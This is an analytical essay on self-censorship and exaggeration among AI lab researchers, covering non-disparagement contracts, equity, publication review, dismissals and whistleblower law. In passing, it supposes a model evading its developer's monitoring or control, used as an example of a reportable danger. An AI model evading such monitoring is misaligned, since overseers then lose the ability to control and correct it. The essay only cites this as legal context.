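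Real silences are probably less fragile than this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran the model with people who sometimes act a little before or after they reach their threshold. In one version, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one speaker has about a 45% chance of joining in at each step. Small gaps between thresholds then seldom stop a cascade, and outcomes become more predictable. If this is right, one timid colleague is unlikely to explain a silence that lasts for years. Such a silence would need a wider gap, with hardly anyone willing to be among the first ten or twenty to speak, or fewer people with doubts.

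In the 2025 discussion, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher described fear of bad publicity in similar terms, saying that very few people act on their own beliefs and almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching. The researcher cited Washington, where quiet influence gave way to a sudden change in what people could say about AI after ChatGPT appeared. Another participant replied that ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do, so people may have changed their minds rather than started voicing views they already held.

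### What a listener should infer from silence

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A researcher who has tested the model has an 80% chance of being concerned if it is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is not. The researcher says nothing.

Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. If concerned researchers always speak, the official will hear nothing about 4 of the dangerous models and 64 of the safe ones. When the official hears nothing about a model, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 4 in 68, or about 6%.

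If half of the concerned researchers keep quiet, the official will hear nothing about 12 of the dangerous models and 72 of the safe ones. The chance that a model he hears nothing about is dangerous is then 12 in 84, or about 14%. If he wrongly assumes that everyone speaks freely, he will estimate 6%, less than half the actual risk. If he orders an outside test whenever the risk is above 10%, he will skip one that he should have ordered. He will overestimate the risk, at 14% instead of 6%, if researchers do speak freely but he suspects that half of those with concerns are hiding them.

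Treating silence as reassurance becomes a larger error as the number of silent people grows. If five researchers form their views independently and none raises a concern, the chance of danger is about 1 in 4,000 if everyone with concerns would have spoken, but about 1 in 30 if half of them would have stayed quiet. Both figures are too low because colleagues who share evidence don't form their views independently, and a large silent staff is much less reassuring than it seems.

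Experiments suggest that listeners can read too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which senders could disclose or withhold information. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told.

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, surveyed students at a Californian university about sensitive political topics. He promised some of them anonymity and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. By one measure, those answers also carried 25% to 50% less information about the students' characteristics and behaviour. Other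 students, paid for accuracy, predicted the average shift fairly well but misjudged who was shifting. An official might likewise know that lab staff soften their views but not know whose statements to discount.

### What insiders report

The former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear around talking publicly" at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. In hindsight, the researcher often saw nothing concrete that seemed worth fearing. For a time they hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. People may therefore stay silent to avoid a penalty that exists mainly in their own expectations.

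The Anthropic employee who favoured a global moratorium reported regularly expressing such views inside the company without finding it "particularly socially costly", but would not expect the same at other labs. This is compatible with the earlier account, which concerns speaking in public rather than to colleagues. Neither account should be assumed typical, because people who find it easy to speak candidly are more likely to join a public discussion, and people who have left a company can describe its atmosphere more freely.

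Some researchers reportedly feared their colleagues' reactions as well as their bosses'. One of the two people who started the discussion paraphrased private conversations with friends at labs, who worried about how much face they would lose if they publicly favoured an international agreement to stop the race. This account is second-hand and comes from a campaigner. The Google DeepMind sceptic did not expect anyone to lose their job for such a statement, but thought senior figures might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers". This would extend the inference about character that Loury described to a whole group. However, an OpenAI employee who opposed a ban defended a colleague's freedom to speak about the issue.

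Official complaint channels prompt similar worries. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected that using these channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such consequences are hard to prove, and employees can easily imagine them where none exist.

No published survey appears to measure how often staff at frontier labs withhold their views on capability, risk or sentience. The closest surveys are about whistleblowing. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most of the insiders in one survey did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. That doubt suggests honest uncertainty as much as fear. The AI Whistleblower Initiative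 (AIWI) has also invited staff at six labs to take an anonymous survey and promised a report.

There is better data on self-censorship in other professions. Orzach cites a survey in which 91% of psychology professors said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in publications. That figure can't be applied to AI labs, but lab staff could be asked the same question. It would be even better to follow Braghieri's design and ask randomly chosen staff the same questions under different degrees of anonymity.

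Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, modelled organisations in which people deny bad news to themselves, and found that this denial spreads when it harms others in the group. Employees who have talked themselves out of a worry will give the same cheerful answer in private as in public, because they are mistaken rather than censoring themselves.

### Pressure to sound alarmed

The post that began the 2025 discussion urged safety-minded people to praise lab employees who publicly opposed the race and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who joined a lab without doing so. This was meant to apply to people who already held such views. One commenter did not want anyone "peer-pressured into making statements that are more extreme than their actual views", but thought this was a distant prospect. Another replied that such pressure was distant only because the norm did not exist yet, and would be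 common once it did.

A third participant called the proposal an attempted threat. One of its authors replied that norms often work without threats, and gave the example of someone who takes all the pizza at a conference and just gets dirty looks and a bad reputation. But fear of these social penalties is enough to make people censor themselves. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2% might keep that to herself or give a higher number among friends who think it is 50%.

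Chen and Ishida modelled experts with long-term reputations to protect and concluded that politically incorrect statements are not necessarily a sign of "blunt honesty", because contrarian statements can also improve an expert's reputation.

Exaggeration makes warnings less informative, just as self-censorship makes silence less informative. In the example of the 100 models, a warning from a researcher who speaks freely raises the official's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 50%, since 16 of the 32 models that researchers warn about are dangerous. Suppose every concerned researcher speaks, and a quarter of the unconcerned also sound the alarm to please their friends. Researchers now warn about 17 dangerous models and 32 safe ones, so a warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 35%, but he will still believe 50% if he doesn't know about the pressure to sound the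 alarm.

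## What speaking can cost: contracts, equity and company permission

The former OpenAI researcher who recalled a "miasma of fear" could seldom name anything concrete to be afraid of, but some departing staff had to sign papers that stated a penalty for criticizing the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them from ever criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation, according to the passage reposted by the blogger Simon Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

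Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares. People who leave a startup normally keep the shares that have vested and give up the others. OpenAI was threatening the vested shares, which departing employees had already earned. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employees had seven days to decide.

A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, but it leaves a former employee free to call the company reckless on the basis of public facts. A non-disparagement agreement forbids that criticism while still allowing praise. Suppose ten researchers sign non-disparagement agreements when they leave a lab, and four of them think the lab is reckless. The public may hear six favourable opinions and no unfavourable ones. Outsiders who don't know about the agreements can't correct for the missing four.

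Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He believed he was forfeiting millions of dollars, according to TIME. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million. Someone who only wanted attention could have got it more cheaply. Few lab researchers have given better evidence of sincerity, though his sacrifice does not show that he was right about the company.

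OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the Vox story. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He could still have been unaware of the provision if he signed without reading closely.

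On May 23 the company told former staff that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Agreements that bound both sides stayed in force.

If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI never carried out its threat. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because nobody who stayed silent would have found out whether the company meant it. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, had signed the agreement. Even after the reversal, when OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, he told TIME in June that he might never get access to equity worth millions because he had given the interview. A private company can often decide who may sell shares and when, so an employee can own shares and be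 unable to sell them.

The number of people the agreements silenced is unknown. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list compiled in May 2024, estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported their release. The list included people who had moved to senior posts at the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and those institutes relied on them to judge OpenAI and other labs. But the list shows only that these people might have signed, and some who did may have had no criticism to make or may not have noticed the clause.

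### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, on a smaller scale. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1.

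He also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic replied that the agreements had been perfectly clear, and that at least one employee had been asked to promise never to mention the clause. McCandlish then said he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. He said people who had signed one could now disclose it, but the company would keep honouring its obligations under agreements that bound both sides.

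Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who now works at Google DeepMind, published one such clause in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. As he quotes it, each party agrees not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so a true remark can break the agreement if it is disparaging. The clause exempts legally protected disclosures. Anthropic had recommended an independent lawyer and offered to pay for one he chose, which he thought was good of the company and more than it had to do.

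Clauses like this are common in severance agreements. Dismissals are often bitter, both sides may know embarrassing things about each other, and exchanging money for mutual silence can suit both. These clauses do more harm when the employer is one of the few organisations that can examine a technology the public is worried about.

### Why shares raise the price of speaking

Equity gives current employees a reason to be careful even without any special clause. Suppose a researcher is halfway through a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her, she keeps $2 million and loses $2 million. If she thinks public criticism carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $200,000. Under OpenAI's old agreement, she would also have had to give up the right to criticise the company after leaving or risk losing the vested $2 million.

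A planned stock-market listing raises these figures. If she expects the share price to double, the same 10% chance of dismissal costs her $400,000. Anthropic was preparing its share sale in September 2026, and the sums were probably much larger for many of its staff than in this example. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned that month.

A stock market listing also affects when people speak. While a company is private, employees usually depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for them to sell some shares. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives a lab unusual leverage, because it can attach conditions to the sale, such as a broad confidentiality agreement. After a listing, employees can sell on the open market, typically after a waiting period of about six months. A researcher with doubts in the month before a listing therefore has a strong reason to wait until she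 has sold her shares, when she will have less reason than ever to stay quiet. If shares are an important cause of silence, candid statements should cluster after vesting dates and share sales.

Securities law also gives companies a reason to keep staff quiet that is unrelated to hiding danger. A company registering shares for sale in the United States has to limit its publicity, and its lawyers will usually tell staff not to talk about the business. But the prospectus must describe the important risks, and investors can sue over misleading omissions, so companies list nearly everything that could go wrong. A prospectus warning about catastrophic risk may therefore be a defensive hedge that makes the danger sound larger than the executives believe it is.

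Owning shares can also give researchers a reason to exaggerate, because investors may take a warning about a model as a sign of its power. Equity discourages only statements that would lower the share price, and it is not obvious which statements would do that for an AI lab.

### Dismissals and the reasons given for them

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had asked three outside researchers for comments on a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company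 had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo that criticised its security, and told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he shared something outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for it, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

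Benjamin De Kraker left xAI in February 2025 over a much smaller matter, a post on X giving his personal ranking of AI models for coding. He put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models and noted that this was where he expected it to rank. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. By his account, which is the main source for the company's reasoning, xAI considered the post a disclosure of confidential information, although Elon Musk, who runs the company, had already discussed Grok 3 in public.

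A company has good reason to stop employees from previewing a product, but xAI probably wouldn't have given the same ultimatum to someone who had ranked Grok 3 first. If so, its staff were under pressure to overstate a model's ability or say nothing about it, whereas Aschenbrenner, if his account is right, was penalized for what his managers saw as overstating a danger.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a case like this, even coworkers usually can't tell why someone was fired. If they think there is a 50% chance that she lost her job for objecting, many will act as if they were certain.

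### Permission to publish

Most researchers never come near dismissal. They meet the company's limits when they ask to publish a paper.

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. According to Reuters, reviewers or managers had asked authors in at least three cases that year not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation algorithms told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges.

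Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left the company earlier that month after a dispute over a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company did not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her.

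Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper fell below the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Some colleagues answered that the company's review normally checked papers for confidential material, not for how well they covered the literature. The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021. A company is entitled to reject weak work, and academic reviewers often demand that authors cite opposing evidence, but Google seems to have applied a stricter standard to a paper that could embarrass it.

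The reported limits at Google DeepMind had more to do with competition. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to persuade more people before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the lab publishing its most influential older papers now. Former staff also described a reluctance to release results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models. Delaying papers to protect trade secrets is ordinary commercial practice, but secrecy alone would not explain a particular reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons.

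If review is lopsided in this way, published research will mislead readers even when every paper is accurate. Suppose a lab's researchers compare their model with rival models ten times, and it wins five. If the company approves publication of all five wins and two of the losses, readers will see the model win five times out of seven, or 71%.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. WIRED's sources said the company had become more reluctant to release findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had replied in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also expected to do something about them because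 it was the one putting AI into the world. OpenAI also said it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its time. It is less reassuring to someone who relies on that company for evidence about job losses, because findings held until there is a solution may go unpublished for years. Researchers can also learn which studies are likely to get approval and stop proposing the others, which leaves no rejected papers and no record that anyone held anything back.

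### Permission to speak to the press

In the 2025 discussion about the race to superintelligence, Nanda described how permission for interviews works. He offered this as a model of large companies generally, not as a description of Google DeepMind's rules.

An employee gets permission to appear on a podcast or talk to a journalist partly because the company trusts them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. They may hold alarming views as long as they don't express them in these interviews. The communications department often requires the right to edit a podcast, so an indiscreet remark may never be broadcast. The host has little reason to resist, because hosts usually want to interview others from the same lab.

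Anyone who causes trouble will probably not get permission next time. Nanda thought dismissal was likely only if someone ignored instructions and kept making inflammatory statements on prominent podcasts, and even then he was not certain. A single remark on an obscure blog might go unnoticed. Speaking to the media without permission would be much more serious than posting something provocative that happened to spread.

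This process can mislead the public without anyone intending it to. The staff who approve interviews are responsible for protecting the company's image, not for judging how important a safety warning is. More senior people could judge that, but they are busy, and an employee needs a good reason to involve them. Nanda considered this normal for a cautious company and thought it revealed little about how the company would handle a dangerous model.

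He tries to say only true things in interviews and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He advises listeners to assume that anyone speaking to a large audience, especially for a large company, is not fully speaking their mind, but listeners who do so still have to guess what he left out. He regretted that some people who heard his long podcast interview might draw the wrong conclusions.

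### Why whistleblower law does not fit an alarming opinion

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. A bank employee who reports fraud can cite the statute that forbids it, but a researcher who thinks her lab is about to train a model that nobody can control usually has no statute to cite, because training the model is legal. No single American law protects whistleblowers in every industry. The federal law that covers a "substantial and specific danger" to the public applies only to government employees, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

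California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and it forbids contracts that prevent such reports. An employee who shows that her report contributed to her dismissal wins unless the company can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule would help in disputes about motive like the one at OpenAI in January, if the law covered the employee and her report.

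Many researchers would not be covered by California's AI whistleblower act, which protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who makes models faster and sees something frightening is not covered, although older California law still protects her if she reports a violation. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The act does not protect employees who tell a newspaper. Winshell (2025), in *California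 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

A safety researcher might think there is a 15% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years and that her company should stop. If she says so in an interview, the law does not protect her, because she has told the wrong audience and has not identified a specific danger. She would be better protected if she told the attorney general that a named model had evaded its monitoring and that the company had not responded. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report a published risk rating that she believed to be dishonest. But it exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. A rating of "very low" that her managers sincerely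 believe would probably be exempt, even if she thinks it is badly wrong.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force is also targeting California's AI laws.

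The European Union's whistleblower directive protects disclosures to a wider audience. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff, and it can protect a public statement if the authorities have failed to act or if the danger is imminent or manifest. From August 2, 2026, the directive applies to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them. Since the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a researcher could report that her company's assessment was inadequate. She would still have to connect her worry to a duty in the act, which is hard if her worry is "we should not be building this." The directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it is of little use to the many lab researchers in San Francisco or London. British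 law has long let workers report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no crime is involved.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect workers who report any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and covers contractors and former employees. Workers could report to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A worker who won a case could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

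Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but find three gaps in it. First, it helps people only after they have spoken, whereas a financial-industry rule penalises companies just for imposing a silencing agreement. That rule matters because employees who don't know an agreement is unenforceable obey it. Second, the bill omits unpaid outside testers, whose access a lab can cut off. Third, it is unclear whether a court would count cancelled shares as retaliation. Double back pay on a year's salary of $400,000 would be $800,000, not enough to replace $2 million in shares.

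As of June 2026 the bill was still in the committee it was referred to on the day it was introduced (Legisletter, *S. 1792*), even though 22 groups had endorsed it (Sen. Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). That month its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House discussion draft, Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and binding safeguards stalled in Congress, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

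These laws define danger in terms of harm to people, property or national security, and none is designed for concerns about a model's own welfare. They would not have protected Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that its chatbot was sentient.

### What the labs promise, and the case for confidentiality

In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, current and former lab staff asked for freedom to voice safety concerns. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It published its policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic was slower to publish its policy. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked labs whether they had a whistleblowing policy and whether the public could read it. Anthropic pointed to its transparency web page and wrote that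 it expected "to share more publicly in the near future".

The survey's other questions are a useful list of what such a policy should settle: whether it covers misleading statements about a model's capabilities and credible safety concerns when no rule has been broken, whether investigators can look into senior management without its approval, and whether any employment or severance agreement could deter someone from disclosing a risk. If a policy promises "no retaliation" without answering these questions, employees have to guess the answers.

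SB 53 now requires large frontier developers, at a minimum, to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. In practice, the channel will often provide little anonymity. If four people ran the test that a report describes, their manager can probably work out who wrote it.

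Labs also have good reasons to keep things confidential. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one, and details of a security flaw are dangerous until it is fixed. Competitors would like to know how a model was trained, and customers expect their conversations to stay private. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the Right to Warn letter, writing that safety work depends on everyone knowing that "we will keep their confidences", as TIME reported. An engineer may admit a mistake in a meeting only if she trusts her colleagues not to tell a reporter. If he is right, more leaks could increase self-censorship inside the company.

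Achiam's argument is strongest for facts that colleagues share in confidence, and it depends on managers acting on those facts. It is a much weaker argument for banning opinions. A researcher can say that she thinks her employer's risk rating is too low without revealing a secret or betraying a colleague. But she will persuade few people, because she has to leave out the evidence that would convince them. Platformer called the June 2024 accusations thin and noted that the signatories' agreements might be the reason.

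A confidential report to an official partly avoids this problem because it can include the evidence. Under SB 53, employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the reports his office has reviewed, without trade secrets.

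## The argument for staying quiet to keep influence inside

Some researchers who keep alarming opinions private are less concerned about their shares than about making their lab safer from within, which they believe would be harder if they spoke bluntly in public. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this position in the 2025 discussion about the race to superintelligence. His main opponent was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants insiders to say publicly if they think the race should stop.

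### The steps of the argument

A safety researcher inside a lab can make its models safer, but how much she achieves depends on whether senior people trust her. If she tells a podcast audience that the race is reckless, she creates a public relations problem and loses some of that trust. Her statement also changes little outside the lab, because Nobel laureates have already warned the public. She therefore does more good by keeping her bluntest opinions for colleagues.

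All of this except the last sentence is factual, although some of it is hard to check. The conclusion also assumes that she may withhold an important belief from the public whenever doing so has better consequences. Someone who thinks she owes the public her honest opinion could accept every factual claim and still tell her to speak.

Nanda didn't call for a ban on superintelligence because he didn't favour one, so by his account he wasn't censoring himself. He thought governments were unlikely to adopt a ban and would probably implement it badly, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every current approach was doomed. The argument about influence matters more for colleagues who privately want the labs to stop.

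He thought those colleagues had to choose, because anyone who considers a ban the most important goal has little reason to work at a lab, while anyone who expects more from gradual improvements should be wary of actions that reduce their influence there. The two campaigners who started the discussion saw a third option. They pointed out that the United States kept building nuclear weapons while signalling support for something better. A researcher could likewise prefer that all labs stop, say so, and do safety work in case the labs don't.

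### What an insider can change

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda said he had found that many safety measures had no opponents but would come very late, or never, unless a safety team did the work. He had once assumed that a company would already have made any improvement worth making. For example, before adding a monitor that detects requests for help with cybercrime, the people who run the product need to know that it rarely blocks ordinary users, costs little and won't disrupt code that other teams depend on. Someone inside the company can test this on its models and hand over finished code, which an academic usually can't do.

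Nanda's manager, Rohin Shah, describes the work similarly. According to Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host who interviewed both men, Shah thinks his team now needs ideas less than it needs people who can fit obviously useful safety features into a complicated organisation.

These people are describing their own jobs, so their accounts are better evidence that insiders can get things done than of how much difference it makes. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is more sceptical. Wiblin told Nanda that, in her view, many technical people join labs hoping to influence big decisions but spend most of their time on research, and may lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda partly agreed, saying that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do it by supplying evidence and code to a few senior colleagues who argue for changes. For most staff, the influence at stake is therefore mainly that of these senior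 colleagues.

The need for company permission also limits what insiders can contribute. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls that publication review dealt mostly with appearances and affected which projects people were willing to take on.

Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who recalled a "miasma of fear", doubts that the inside strategy has worked at all. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that safety researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turn language models into commercial products. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model trained this way to a model that had learned only from examples and had more than 100 times as many parameters. Paul Christiano, who worked on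 the technique at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

Nanda partly agrees with Ngo about the overlap. He told 80,000 Hours that safety work which doesn't advance a model's capabilities is probably bad safety work, because the goal is to get models to do what people want. He thinks the right test is whether the work helps safety more than capabilities. Ngo thinks researchers too easily persuade themselves that their own work passes. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe how the past decade would have gone without those researchers.

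### What bluntness costs

Nanda thought that senior figures at the labs already trusted safety researchers as a group somewhat less after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and its board tried to remove Sam Altman. Blunt public statements could make this worse. If he is right, a researcher who speaks out could reduce leaders' trust in her colleagues as well as in her. He added that even a company that decided to sound the alarm would want to choose its own words.

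In the interview he recommended a reputation as a neutral technical adviser who calls out scaremongering and says plainly when something is concerning, so that people listen when it matters. That reputation requires candour at work, so his argument can justify a researcher being quieter on a podcast than in a meeting, but not being quiet in both.

He suggested that people who want to change a lab's culture write an internal memo and circulate it widely, or post real examples of alarming model behaviour in popular company channels. He thought this would create less resistance than public statements. But he also thought it would be extremely hard and could backfire, and it was not one of his own priorities. Soares agreed that brave internal efforts were probably even better than public statements for researchers with a low profile, but he wanted people who already give interviews to be frank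 in them too.

Soares had in mind a friendly aside, before or after the technical conversation, that the whole situation is crazy and stopping would be better, rather than a two-hour denunciation of the speaker's employer. Nanda expected that someone who did this would probably lose permission to give interviews, perhaps after a warning. Soares thought a company that punished an employee for agreeing with some of the field's most eminent scientists was using her to look responsible, and that she would probably do more good elsewhere. Another participant found it hard to imagine that a company that punished people for telling the truth would listen to them in a crisis.

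Nanda replied that large companies are not coherent enough to support this inference, because the people who approve interviews are not the people who build models, make launch decisions or set policy positions. Soares accepted the point but argued that if the first warning was only bureaucratic habit, the researcher should contest it and would then learn whether senior people stood behind it.

Nanda's reply is good, but it also weakens his own case. If departments are so loosely connected that a researcher can learn little about the engineers from a strict press office, then she may not lose much influence with the engineers by annoying the press office. The damage would be serious mainly if she offended a senior executive, and Nanda did say that a chief executive's opinions affect every department.

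A safety team can have some influence without being liked. Nanda praised the labs' written safety frameworks for creating "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for offensive cyber capabilities, the company had already said it would have safeguards ready at the next threshold, so interest in developing them suddenly grew. A safety team can invoke such a commitment even if executives find its members tiresome, at least until the company rewrites the framework.

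Insiders who stay quiet may also lose some independence of judgment without noticing. Ngo recalls Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer, because it would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. He now thinks he had flinched from doubting someone powerful. He also discovered that he had once downvoted a forum post on criticism of AI companies, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he also finds it takes active effort to hold a very different view from the people around him.

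### Whether one more voice matters

Soares mainly objects that officials treat calm insiders as evidence of safety. In his experience, most people who follow AI, especially policymakers, are unsure whether the danger is real. He sees a huge difference between lab staff saying that there is a lot of risk and saying "please shut everyone down including me". He wrote that several elected officials had pointed out to him that they were not hearing the second message. This is a campaigner's report of private conversations, but an official would plausibly ask why people who expect a disaster aren't asking anyone to stop.

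A researcher's silence can later be recorded as approval. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, so an outsider had little chance of knowing that he had not supported the scaling.

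Nanda doubted that more people speaking out would help. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. He thought that even if half of all lab safety staff did, the other half would disagree and officials would see only a mess. But an official who learned that a lab's safety staff were evenly split on whether to stop would know far more than one who had heard only technical talks.

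In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms petitioned the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is over twenty times Nanda's figure, but the employees did not ask for a shutdown, so people who oppose one could sign. Still, the petition suggests that far more staff will speak publicly if they can do so together and in moderate terms.

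The attention one researcher can attract by speaking publicly has varied enormously. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million within two days, and Jacob Coxon's drew more than 100 million that September. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to reach and a more receptive political climate, since Coxon's argument was not new. Views measure attention rather than changes in policy, and all three were leaving their jobs. Still, a researcher judging only by the reaction to Sharma's post would have badly underestimated the attention Coxon's would get seven months later.

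Nanda also argued that a public statement would probably either go unnoticed and not matter, or be noticed and reduce his influence. This leaves out the good that a noticed statement might do. Let p be the chance that people notice, G the good it does outside if they do, and C the harm from lost influence inside. The expected effect of speaking is p × (G − C). A small p makes the decision less important, but speaking is still better whenever G is larger than C. The case for silence is stronger if colleagues are more likely than the public to notice, which is probably true of an obscure podcast.

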